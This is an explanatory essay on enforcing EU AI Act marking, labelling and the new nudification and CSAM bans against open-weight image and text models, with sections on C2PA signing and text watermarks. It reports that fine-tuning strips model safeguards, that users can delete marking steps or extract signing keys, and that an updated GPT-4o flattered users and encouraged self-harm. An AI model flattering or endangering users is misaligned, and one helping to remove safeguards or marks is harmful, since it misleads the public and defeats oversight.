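# Can obligations attached to where AI outputs land be enforced against open-weight models?

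## What does it mean to attach a duty to where an AI output lands?

Output-based jurisdiction is a legal rule that brings an AI system under a country's law because people there use or see its output, wherever the system comes from or runs. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains such a rule. South Korea's AI Framework Act, in effect since January 2026, contains a comparable one. Both laws also impose duties concerning the outputs themselves, mainly to disclose that a picture, recording or text came from AI.

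Rules like these are easiest to picture applied to a company that runs the system on its own servers, has accounts for its customers and can change the system overnight. But anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and run it at home, with no company between them and the pictures or text they make. Whether a country can enforce its law then depends on who else contributed to the output, what they knew about it, and whether the country has any power over them.

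### Weights, and what people do with them

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes them as the parameters that let a model process an input and generate an output. For practical purposes, the weights are the model, stored as a set of files that suitable software can load to turn a written prompt into a picture. Some developers keep the files on their own servers and offer access through an app or an interface that other programs can send requests to. Others publish the files but usually hold back the training data and code, which is why "open-weight" is more accurate than the common term "open source".

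Running a published model requires no special status. The instructions in *oboro* (2025), a paper on an open image model, are to accept a licence, log in to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, download the files and install some supporting software. Hardware has been the bigger obstacle, but it is shrinking. Black Forest Labs' model card for *FLUX.2 klein base 4B* lists 13 gigabytes of graphics memory as enough for a model with 4 billion weights, which a consumer graphics card can provide. By June 2026 a version was due to ship preloaded on an ASUS laptop, and Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 is now on device* (2026) set a target of under five seconds per image with 8 gigabytes. *The Weight Is Over* (2026) describes how to run the same model family on still more machines by replacing the bulky component that reads the prompt with a small add-on that keeps much of its quality, with everything running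 on the user's device.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, typically on a much smaller set of examples, to adapt its weights to a style, language or task. It can also remove a model's tendency to refuse certain requests. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable safeguards. They think that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, and that developers can at most make this onerous. Filters that screen prompts or finished pictures from outside the model are weaker still, because whoever runs the model can switch them off.

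The developer also cannot recall the file. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI reverted to an earlier one. OpenAI cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. Hugging Face could delete its copy, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts deletion as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but copies on private disks and other sites would still work. Sometimes there is no main copy to delete. The US telecommunications agency NTIA gives the example of Mixtral 8x7b, which Mistral AI released over BitTorrent, a network where users send files directly to one another.

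Logging fails because the prompt and the picture never leave the user's machine. The developer can publish a corrected model, but users may decline it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open-weight releases "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot recall them once they are out. This concession is notable because Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, publishes open-weight models itself.

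### Establishment, market and output

Legislatures have older ways of tying a law to their territory. An establishment rule covers people and firms based in the country. A market rule, the usual approach in product safety law, covers anyone who supplies a product there, wherever they are based. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act contains both, along with the output rule.

*The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) includes the case of a firm in Lagos that uses AI to calculate credit-risk scores. An EU establishment rule does not cover the firm, because it has no European office. A market rule does not cover it either, as long as it keeps the AI system in Nigeria and supplies only the scores. An output rule can cover it once a lender in the EU relies on a score.

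According to *Recital 22*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the Act, the output rule is meant "to prevent the circumvention" of the Act and to protect people in the Union from the results of systems run abroad. Its example is a European firm that sends data lawfully collected in the Union to a contractor abroad and receives the results of a high-risk system that never enters the Union. Bartylla, in *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It*, calls this AI-outsourcing. He distinguishes it from AI-offshoring, in which the firm that wants the result runs the system itself in another country, as when a headquarters outside the EU uses AI to assess applicants for a job inside it.

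South Korea's Act is worded more loosely, covering conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* suggests that an indirect effect on the market may be enough. The National Assembly of Viet Nam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* is more traditional and applies to foreigners who take part in AI activities in the country, such as developing, providing or using a system.

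An output rule can cover far more than outsourcing. The law firm Slaughter and May warns in its briefing *The EU AI Act* that a single AI-made item, produced in India and shared on social media in the EU, could bring its original provider under the Act, although Commission guidelines say that incidental or unforeseeable use should not do so by itself. Bartylla objects that the person who uses the output triggers the rule, while most of the consequences fall on the provider. He would exempt providers who have done everything reasonable to keep their outputs out of the EU. A company with an online service might do this by warning customers or limiting access. The developer of an open-weight model can put a warning in the licence but cannot see whether anyone heeds it.

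### Making a rule and compelling obedience

International lawyers distinguish jurisdiction to prescribe, the power to make rules for people or conduct, from jurisdiction to enforce, the power to compel compliance. States have wide latitude to prescribe, but Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* explains that they need a "genuine connection" to what they regulate. A substantial effect within the state can provide that connection. For example, American antitrust law applies to foreign conduct that was meant to have, and did have, a substantial effect in the United States. Output-based jurisdiction rests on a similar idea.

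A state can mostly enforce its rules only within its own territory. In *International jurisdiction law*, Ryngaert traces this principle to the *Lotus* case of 1927, which arose when Turkey prosecuted a French ship's officer after a collision at sea. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a rule permits it. A French authority may therefore have a rule that validly applies to someone in Brazil but be unable to send officers there to seize a laptop. It needs Brazil's help or something within its own reach, such as the person's assets in France or a company there that can carry out the order. South Korea tries to secure that reach in advance by requiring foreign AI businesses above a certain size to appoint a representative with a Korean address.

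Even a state's power to prescribe is more limited than the *Lotus* judgment suggests. Writing about criminal law, Ryngaert sees a problem of fair notice when a state punishes someone for online content that its residents opened but that was never aimed at them, since no uploader can know every criminal law in the world. He accepts that states may pursue people abroad who set up artificial arrangements to escape a law, but not that they may use this ground against genuine dealings between outsiders with no further link to the state. The firm that sends its data abroad and takes the results back closely fits the description of evasion, but a hobbyist running a model at home does not. An output rule is therefore harder to justify, as well as to enforce, against private people who use open-weight models.

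### One picture, three countries

Suppose a company in Japan publishes the weights of an image model. A stranger fine-tunes it to make more convincing photographs of faces and uploads the new version to a model host, a site that stores model files for download. A user in Brazil downloads that version to a laptop and uses it to make a picture of a politician at a rally that never took place. The user posts the picture on a social network, and people in France see it.

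The Japanese developer knows how it trained the model and which safeguards it added, and it controlled both, along with the licence, until release. It doesn't know about the rally picture and could not have stopped it. The modifier knows what the fine-tuning changed, and may have removed the developer's safeguards on purpose or by accident, but like the developer, it cannot see the user. The model host can see which account uploaded the file and perhaps which accounts downloaded it, and it can delist the file. It never sees a prompt or a picture unless it also runs models for customers on its own machines, in which case it is much closer to an ordinary online service.

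The user knows everything relevant here: what the prompt was, that the rally is invented, and where the picture went first. The user also decides whether any marking software stays switched on. The platform, meaning the social network, sees the picture and the account that posted it, and can add a notice, hide the post in one country or delete it. It may not know that the picture came from AI. The audience in France usually knows the least and can only report the post or pass it on, but the audience's location makes this a matter for French or EU law.

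Open weights "unbundle control", as the essay *Responsibility follows control* puts it, so each participant holds a piece of the control that a single company would otherwise hold. Statutes do not yet fully account for this division. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) find in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that the EU Act is based on a largely linear chain from model to system to the organisation using it, and that it barely addresses the sites and cloud services that host large numbers of models.

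The same user could make the same picture through a company's online service, which would change who can act but not necessarily the model. According to its announcement, Black Forest Labs offers *FLUX.2 klein* both through its online interface and as weights to run locally.

| Step | Open model on the user's laptop | Company's online service |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing the prompt | Only the model's own training, which fine-tuning can undo | The company, through training and separate filters |
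| Recording who made what | The user, if anyone | The company, through customer accounts and logs |
| Marking the picture | The user's software, if left switched on | The company, before the customer receives the file |
| Correcting or withdrawing the model | Nobody, for copies already downloaded | The company, for all customers at once |
| Removing the posted picture | The platform | The platform |

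The last row is the same in both columns. Once the customer has saved the picture, the company cannot track it online either, and the customer may crop it, edit it or try to remove its mark. A company's advantage is that before delivery it can refuse the request, record it or mark the picture.

### Marking, labelling and bans

Marking, a form of disclosure, means putting a machine-readable sign in or on an output to show that it came from AI. The sign can be a hidden signal in the picture or signed information in the file. Marking is most naturally done when the system produces the output. An online service can mark everything it delivers, but a local copy can run without that step, as Tse and colleagues point out. Fine-tuning or other changes can also remove a marking mechanism that the developer built into the weights.

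Labelling means telling people, in a form they can see or hear, that content is AI-generated or altered. South Korea's Act requires businesses to do this when they use AI to provide images, sound or video that are hard to tell from reality, with some leeway for artistic work. Anyone who knows where the content came from can label it without controlling the model. The Brazilian user could type "made with AI" under the picture in seconds. The social network could display a notice just as easily, but it must first learn the picture's origin from the user, a surviving mark or some other evidence. If its software can read the mark, the network could add the label automatically.

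A ban makes certain outputs unlawful even if their maker discloses that AI produced them. Sexual abuse imagery of children is the clearest case, and Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making it synthetically. A platform can often recognise such an image from its content and remove it without working out whether a model produced it, or which one. Other bans depend on facts that neither the image nor a perfect AI mark could establish, such as whether the person in an intimate image agreed to it.

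## Whom does European law bind when the model is open-weight?

The AI Act splits disclosure between two roles. The provider, who develops an AI system and supplies it under their own name, is responsible for marking. The deployer, who uses the system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes, is responsible for labelling. A company that runs an online image service is plainly a provider, and an advertising agency that uses the service is plainly a deployer. With an open-weight model, several people may handle the weights before a picture appears, and there may be no provider or deployer among them.

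Article 50(2), which Jarovsky (2026) quotes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as AI-generated. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, given the cost and the state of the art. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a mark is not enough if nobody has the means to read it. Systems that only assist with standard editing are exempt, and the Commission also excludes source code and messages that pass only between machines.

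The labelling duty in Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, meaning AI-generated or AI-altered images, sound or video that would falsely pass for authentic. Deployers must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Artistic and satirical deepfakes have special disclosure rules.

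Much of what follows is the Commission's reading of these provisions, which is not settled law. The Commission published a *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026) on 8 May, took comments until 3 June and adopted the final text on 20 July. The law firm Covington (2026) described the draft as non-binding and as the first Commission guidance on the whole of Article 50. The final version is also non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

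### When an output counts as used in the Union

In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act after this summer's changes, the output rule in Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers based outside the EU whenever people use their system's output in the Union. Read literally, the rule would apply even if the only output used there were one picture forwarded to a phone in Lyon. Recital 22 is narrower because it refers to output *intended* for use in the Union. A recital helps to interpret an article but cannot replace its words, so the difference in scope remains. The Commission's guidelines take a position between the two, with one test for foreign providers and a stricter one for foreign deployers.

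Point 10 of the guidelines says that "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use should not alone trigger" the obligations for providers. This protects only providers who have not placed their system on the Union market or put it into service there. The Act's definition of a provider includes people who supply a system free of charge, so the ordinary market rule covers a developer in Seoul who offers a free image generator to Europeans, regardless of how foreseeable any particular picture was. The Commission also reserves the power of national authorities to treat a foreign system's outputs as non-compliant even when its provider escapes the duty, though it is hard to see whom they would then fine.

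Foreign deployers have less room to avoid the Act. Under point 13, the labelling duty applies when the deployer itself foresees that people will see or use the output in the Union, and posting a deepfake "on the globally accessible internet" counts as foreseeing this. The duty does not apply if the content arrives through channels that the deployer could neither foresee nor control. A business in Chile that puts a deepfake on its public website for Chilean customers therefore seems to be covered, even if it has never sold anything in Europe. This raises Ryngaert's problem of fair notice again, although the burden is lighter because the Act requires a label, whereas Ryngaert was writing about criminal punishment.

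### Why weights alone fall outside

Article 2(12) of the AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to Article 50. An open-source image generator is subject to Article 50, so its provider has the same duty to mark outputs as the provider of a closed one.

Article 50(2) does not cover weights published on their own, because it binds providers of AI *systems* and a model by itself is not a system. Under Recital 97, a model becomes a system only with further components, such as a user interface. According to points 24 and 27 of the European Commission's guidelines, people who publish free and open-source components, including models, therefore have no obligations under Article 50 as long as the components do not amount to a system. Providers of general-purpose models and other generative models are also outside the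 article. The Commission only encourages them to build marking into the model, partly because this would make compliance easier for whoever turns the model into a product.

The second of these points has nothing to do with licences. Many open-weight releases carry restrictions, such as a ban on commercial use, that keep them from being open source in the usual sense, but under Article 50 their developers are in the same position as those who permit everything.

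The line between a model and a system is hard to find in practice because developers rarely release weights alone. A release page may also offer a script that turns a prompt into a picture, a graphical interface or a demonstration that runs in the browser. The demonstration is surely a system and the weights file alone is surely not, although the Commission's wording is awkward. It exempts components that do not constitute a system "in part or in whole", and a strict reader could object that weights are the main part of any image generator. The Commission can hardly have meant this, because the same paragraph encourages model developers to do voluntarily what the strict reading would oblige them to do. Scripts fall somewhere between the two. This creates a perverse incentive, because a developer who leaves the interface to others has fewer duties than one who supplies an interface with marking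 switched on.

Article 55(1)(b) of the Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, to mitigate that risk. The Commission says that marking at the level of the model may, where appropriate, be part of the mitigation. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, could therefore ask for it, but the ordinary image model that people run on a laptop is unlikely to fall into this category.

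The Act also excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, along with their outputs. The exclusion ends once the system or its outputs serve another purpose, so a "research only" notice on a public image generator gives its provider little protection.

### Four cases

In the earlier example, a Japanese company published the weights of an image model. If it released only the weights, Article 50 does not bind it, because publishing a model is not supplying a system. This holds even if thousands of Europeans download the weights and their pictures are all over French social media. If the company also runs an online service with the same model, it is the provider of that service and must mark the service's outputs. The stranger who fine-tuned the weights and uploaded the new version is in the same position as the company, because fine-tuning creates a new model.

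Now suppose a start-up in Lisbon wraps those weights in a desktop app and gives the app away. The start-up is a provider, and everything in Article 50(2) applies to it. It may rely on a mark that the Japanese company built into the model, but it must be able to demonstrate that the mark meets the legal standard. This duty applies whoever the app's users are. In the Commission's example, a family that makes deepfakes for its Christmas card doesn't have to label them, but the provider must still have marked the pictures. Publishing the app as open source doesn't remove the duty either. Once the app is on someone else's computer, though, the start-up depends on the user not to tamper with the marking step, so what the law requires of it will depend heavily on how "as far as technically feasible" is interpreted.

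The third case is a foreign advertiser. A furniture company in Canada runs an open model on its own machines to make a film star appear to praise a sofa, and buys space for the advertisement on French websites. The company is a deployer because it decided to use the system and how to use it. Since it also knew that people in France would see the result, it must label the advertisement. Its designers have no such duty personally, because employees acting under instructions are not separate deployers. If the company had ordered an advertisement from an agency and let the agency decide whether to use AI, the agency would be the deployer. If the company had shown the advertisement only on Canadian television and a viewer had copied it to a European forum, the company could argue that the channel was unforeseeable and outside its control.

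Using an open model may give this company a second duty. The Commission's guidelines treat a firm that develops a generative system in-house and uses it to make deepfakes as both provider and deployer. If the Canadian company assembled its system from downloaded weights, it probably has to mark the advertisement as well as label it. A competitor that made the same advertisement with a commercial online service would only have to label it, because the service's provider would have to mark it.

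Hobbyists fall outside the Act's definition of a deployer, which excludes personal, non-professional use. Article 2(10) repeats the exclusion for people "using AI systems in the course of a purely personal, non-professional activity". The European Commission applies this exclusion even when the output reaches the public. Its examples, in point 19, include individuals who in a personal capacity generate deepfakes "disseminated on social media". Commentary on the May draft is not a safe guide on this point, since the final text is now the Commission's position.

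So if the user in Brazil posted the fake rally picture out of conviction or boredom, the Act does not require a label, even if millions of people in France see the post. But anyone who regularly gains an economic benefit from the activity counts as professional, as does anyone acting on behalf of a professional deployer. The Act therefore covers a freelancer whom the rival campaign pays to make the same picture, though the picture itself would not show which of them made it.

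The social network where the picture appears is not a deployer either, if it only carries what others made. In point 16 the Commission "strongly encouraged" such services to preserve marks and labels and to help people detect AI content. This does not affect any duties they have under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In the rally example, then, Article 50 may not bind the developer, the modifier, the private user or the platform. The only other party it might bind is whoever supplied the software in which the user ran the weights.

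### Assembling a system for one's own use

The hobbyist could still be a provider. An organisation can become one without selling anything. The Commission gives the example of a public authority that develops a chatbot in-house and puts it into service for its own use under its own name. A company that modifies an existing system, for instance with new training data, and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider of a new system, while the original provider stays responsible for the old one.

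A literal reading supports treating private people the same way. The definition of a provider includes natural persons, and someone who connects downloaded weights to a home-made script has, in a sense, developed a system and put it into service for their own use. The personal exclusion does not help them, because it covers only the obligations of deployers. The Commission says in point 20 that provider obligations for a system continue even when the person using it is exempt.

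The hobbyist is probably not a provider. The definition requires someone to place a system on the market or put it into service "under their own name or trademark", and a person tinkering alone has no reason to put a name on anything. The Commission's examples of own use all involve organisations. It would also be odd to require the hobbyist to mark pictures that perhaps nobody else will see and to supply a means of detecting the marks. Many hobbyists only install a program that somebody else wrote and load weights into it, which looks more like using another person's system than developing one.

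This changes if the hobbyist packages the weights and the script together and posts the package for others. Posting it is supply, even if it is free, and a username on a model-sharing site could well count as a name. The hobbyist may therefore have no obligations when generating ten thousand pictures privately, but become a provider by sharing the package.

### The code of practice

The EU had a chance to involve model developers through its code of practice on AI-generated content, which it drew up alongside the guidelines. Under the first draft, developers of generative models who signed the code would have made firm commitments to provide for marking in the models themselves. A second draft followed on 5 March 2026, and in the final code, dated 10 June, the measures for models are voluntary even for companies that sign.

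The retreat fits the structure of the Act. Under Article 50(7), providers and deployers of systems can use a code that the Commission finds adequate to show that they meet their duties to mark and label. A developer who releases only weights has no such duty, and so no compliance to show. The first draft therefore went beyond what the law requires of these developers and gave them little in return.

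For companies that do have duties, signing the code has advantages. The European Commission says that authorities will focus on whether a signatory has followed the code, and may treat its commitments as a mitigating factor when they set a fine. Companies that do not sign may comply by other means, but they should expect more requests for information and should prepare a comparison of their own measures with those in the code. A signatory that opts out of a section loses the benefit for that section. These advantages could matter to the start-up in Lisbon, but they give a publisher of bare weights no reason to sign.

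Article 50(7) also lets the Commission adopt binding common rules if it finds a code inadequate, but these too would apply only to providers and deployers covered by Article 50. A European duty to mark the outputs of model weights released on their own would probably require amending the Act or, for the few models that qualify, relying on its systemic-risk provisions.

### Dates, fines and authorities

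| | Marking | Labelling | Ban on systems for abusive sexual images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Providers | Deployers | Providers, and deployers who use a system for this purpose |
| Applies from | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before August | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Highest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |

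The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. This matters for open models because the firms that package them are often small. If the Lisbon start-up has a turnover of €2 million, it can be fined at most €60,000 for unmarked pictures.

The later date for existing systems was a compromise. The Commission had proposed to wait until 2 February 2027, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, and Parliament and Council brought the date forward. Old systems have no permanent exemption. An open-source image generator available since 2023 must now mark its outputs if someone is still responsible for it as provider. That provider can publish an updated version, but copies installed years ago will keep producing unmarked pictures.

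Deepfakes made before 2 August 2026 need no label, but an AI-written text on a matter of public interest needs one if its deployer publishes it after that date. An online service's records may show when a deepfake was made. If the model ran on a private computer, the only record may be the file's date, which the user can change, so a deployer could falsely claim that a newer deepfake was made before the cutoff.

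The AI Office supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company provides both. Authorities in the member states supervise most of the others, and the European Data Protection Supervisor is responsible for the EU's own institutions. So if a developer builds an app on its own general-purpose open model, the AI Office supervises the app, but if someone else builds a nearly identical app on the same weights, a national authority does. For labelling obligations, the AI Office is competent only where the company that provides both model and system is also the deployer. Open weights encourage different parties to take on these roles, so national authorities will do most of the supervision. They can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach.

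### The ban on systems for abusive sexual images

Marking and labelling rules assume that the output is allowed. For two kinds of material, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus" that amended the AI Act, goes further and bans the systems that make it. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the ban has applied since 2 December.

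It has two parts, both of which Jarovsky quotes. Article 5(1)(ba) concerns systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. Article 5(1)(bb) concerns systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, as defined in a 2011 EU directive, unless national law provides a defence. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), an explainer from the international network of hotlines for reporting such material, lists examples of what the defence can cover, including certain criminal investigations and authorised testing of AI systems. Both parts apply to placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it. The first part does not cover edits that neither expose more of a person's body nor change the nature of a sexual act,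 such as brightening an existing nude photograph.

Article 5(1a) narrows these provisions, which would otherwise catch nearly every capable image generator. A provider breaks the ban if the system's intended purpose is to produce the material, as with an app that advertises undressing people. A provider of a general system breaks it only if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the way the system is built and a user can get it "without requiring significant technical modification". The system must also lack reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent the material and to correct observed or reported misuse. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

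Much will depend on what counts as a significant technical modification. Suppose the Lisbon app blocks nude pictures of real people with a filter that users can switch off in a settings file. Switching it off can hardly be significant. Training the model on a thousand explicit photographs probably is. The most common method, downloading an add-on that somebody else has trained, falls between the two. These add-ons, often called LoRAs, are small files of extra weights that change what a base model draws. Making one takes some skill, but loading it may take only a few clicks. If the test is how much effort went into making the add-on, the app's provider is safe, but if it is how much effort the user needs to load it, the provider may be responsible for a whole range of other people's files. The second reading seems harsh, though less so for a provider whose app includes a menu for browsing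 those files.

Safeguards raise a similar difficulty, because users of a downloadable app can remove them. If "reliably prevent" is the standard, few local image generators could meet it. The words "reasonable and adequate" suggest instead that a provider must do what a careful provider of that kind of software would do, such as removing sexual images from the training data and promptly publishing corrected versions. This second reading is more plausible, because the first would come close to banning general image generators that run locally, and INHOPE stresses that the law is not a blanket ban on image tools.

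Consent makes the provider's task even harder. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a commentary for a Swedish internet-freedom site, points out that a tool can hardly verify whether the person in a picture agreed to it. Alexandersson expects companies to block too much rather than too little because the fines are so high. A cautious provider would refuse all realistic nudity of anyone who looks identifiable, including people who want pictures of themselves.

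The ban on certain AI systems may not cover people who publish only weights. The open-source exemption does not apply to prohibited systems, but the ban, like Article 50, is worded for an "AI system". Alexandersson says that the ban does not obviously cover the distribution of weights, but also that a developer who fine-tunes a permitted open model, or makes a LoRA, to digitally undress people is the provider of a prohibited system and may not share the files on sites available in the EU. These two positions are hard to reconcile.

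The purpose of the ban supports the second position. A LoRA made to undress people has no innocent use, and it would be absurd if its maker could avoid the ban by leaving out the interface. The wording supports the first position. A LoRA cannot produce anything without a base model and software to run both, and the Commission does not treat components as systems in its guidelines on Article 50. Those guidelines do not govern Article 5, and a court might well read "system" more broadly to avoid a loophole for abuse. But violations carry fines of up to €35 million, and courts are usually reluctant to read penalty provisions broadly. The ban would much more easily cover a LoRA published with an installer or a ready-made workflow.

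The Commission has not settled the matter. It issued draft guidelines on the new bans when they took effect and is inviting comments until 8 January 2027 (European Commission, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*). Until there is a final version, and to some extent afterwards, people who publish weights and add-ons will be relying on a definition that was written with other problems in mind and could have been drafted more carefully on weights. EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that legislators rushed the bans and bypassed the Act's own procedure for adding them. In *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the plan to ban sexualised deepfakes, which overwhelmingly affect women, but asked for careful drafting to protect legitimate uses.

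Alexandersson claims that a private user who generates such a picture on a home computer directly breaches Article 5. This is doubtful, because the ban on use in Article 5(1a) applies to a "deployer", and the Act's definition of that word excludes personal, non-professional use. The Commission's press release does say that these systems cannot be "used in the EU", with no exception for private homes, and one could argue that a prohibition is not among the "obligations of deployers" from which Article 2(10) releases private people. But even then, the ban would apply only to deployers as the Act defines them. Someone who makes abusive images at home for no gain is more likely to be outside the AI Act, however serious the conduct.

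Alexandersson expects national criminal law to deal with most private users, and cites Swedish offences such as unlawful breach of privacy, defamation and child pornography crimes. The AI Act gives victims some help against those who supply the tools. They can complain to the authorities or, according to the European Commission, enforce the bans "directly in court". People outside the Union have no such protection, and EDRi objects that companies can still export systems that the EU prohibits at home.

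Criminal law may also close part of the gap around modified models. In June 2026, Parliament and Council provisionally agreed to revise the 2011 directive on child sexual abuse, and INHOPE reports that the new rules address AI systems "specifically designed or adapted" to produce abuse material. "Adapted" is a good description of an open model that someone has fine-tuned for this purpose. The agreement still needs formal adoption, and each member state will then have to write it into its own law.

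## How are AI outputs marked, and who has to run the marking step?

A separate program usually marks a model's outputs, either during generation or just afterwards, although developers can also train a mark into the weights. In an online service, the provider runs this program and customers have no access to it. People who download the weights choose whether to run the program themselves, and can often remove it by deleting a few lines of code.

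### Signed metadata

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) explains that a picture file has room for text about the picture, such as the name of the tool that made it. Anyone can edit this text, so it is weak evidence by itself. The best-known standard for securing it comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which *AI Watermarking* (2026) describes as an open organisation that works with groups across industry and policy.

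Under the C2PA standard, the program that creates a picture writes a statement about its origin and computes a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the picture. It then signs both with a private key. The viewer's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature against a list of trusted signers. If both checks pass, the viewer knows who signed the statement and that nobody has changed the picture since. But people can remove the statement, and a screenshot of the picture doesn't include it.

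A company that generates pictures on its own servers can keep the private key for signing them there. An app that works offline has to contain the key, and a skilled user could extract it and sign false statements in the app maker's name, for example that a genuine news photograph came from AI. The app could instead request each signature from the maker's server, but the server would have to accept the information the app sent, and the user could still save the picture unsigned.

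The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) requires companies that sign it to keep their signing keys confidential unless the circumstances do not permit it, and gives "a local deployment scenario" as an example. The Lisbon start-up with the free desktop app could therefore follow the code while using a key that its users can copy, which would make its signatures much weaker evidence.

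### Watermarks in pictures and sound

A watermark changes the content itself. In a digital image, each pixel's colour is a set of numbers, and a simple program can hide a pattern by changing the last binary digit of many of these numbers. Nobody can see the pattern, but ordinary compression tends to destroy it. More robust methods spread the pattern across the frequencies that make up the image, which takes more computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes watermarks for sound as subtle patterns in the audio waves.

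Programs of this kind need no access to the model, because they take a finished picture or recording and return a slightly altered one. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, two developers of open image models, mark the output of some of their models this way, with an open-source library that can both write and read the watermark. The library adds the watermark after the model generates the picture and before it is saved. A user who deletes that step gets the same picture without a mark, and a programmer who builds a new interface for the weights may never think to include it.

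Another method marks the image during generation. Most image diffusion models start from random noise and turn it into a picture in many small steps. The software can hide a pattern in the starting noise, and a detector can later estimate that noise and look for the pattern. This ties the mark more closely to the picture, but it does not help if a stranger runs the model, because the stranger's software supplies the noise and can leave out the pattern.

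### Watermarks in text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary. A separate program turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. This program can leave a watermark by influencing which token it draws.

The best-known scheme comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, a 2023 paper by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues that an Adobe explainer summarises. Before each token is chosen, the program combines a secret key with the preceding text to produce a number that looks random but can be reproduced by anyone with the key. It uses this number to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token. The lists change from one token to the next, so a word that is green in one sentence may be red in the next.

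*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) uses this scheme with a quarter of the vocabulary green and a bonus of 2.3, which makes a green token about ten times more likely relative to a red one. If "overcast" and "grey" were equally likely before the bonus and only "overcast" is green, the model will now choose "overcast" over "grey" about 91% of the time. The text remains sensible because a green word that was a million times less likely than "grey" is still a hundred thousand times less likely.

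The detector needs the key but not the model. It reconstructs the lists, counts the green tokens and calculates how far the count exceeds what chance would produce:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

T is the number of tokens, γ is the fraction of the vocabulary that is green, and G is the number of green tokens in the text. Unmarked text should contain about γT green tokens, and the square root is the standard deviation, which is how far the count typically differs from that number by chance.

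With γ = 0.25, an unmarked text of 200 tokens would contain 50 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the detector counts 90, z is 40 divided by 6.1, or about 6.5. Fewer than one in a billion unmarked texts would have a count that high. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked texts needs only about 65 green tokens to flag a text.

Watermarks are harder to detect in short texts because z grows with the square root of the length. A 50-token passage with the same proportion of green tokens would score only about 3.3. The calculation also assumes that each token is independent of the others, which isn't true of repetitive writing. InfoQ (2026) mentions standard blocks of code and configuration files, whose small vocabulary can look like a preference for green tokens and cause a false positive.

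Later schemes avoid the bonus. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) describes one that follows Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text and an earlier proposal, made in 2022 by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The program does not change the model's probabilities and uses the key to supply the random number that determines each draw. The detector then checks whether the choices in the text match the key. Scharff and colleagues note that schemes like this, unlike the red-green scheme, preserve the model's probabilities when averaged over all possible keys.

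Both approaches work only where more than one next word is plausible. In Anthropic's example, the word after "Principia" in the title of Newton's most famous work has to be "Mathematica", so the key cannot affect it. A chatty letter therefore carries a stronger mark than a list of facts or code of the same length.

Both approaches also depend on the program that draws the tokens. A company runs this program on its own servers, where customers cannot replace it. Anyone with the weights can use a different program, which is why Scharff and colleagues consider all these methods incompatible with models that users run themselves. Users can produce unmarked text without trying to evade anything, because any software that draws tokens in the ordinary way leaves out the mark. Shipping the key with the weights would not solve the problem, because people could then use the key to forge the mark or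 work out which words to change.

### What the code of practice requires

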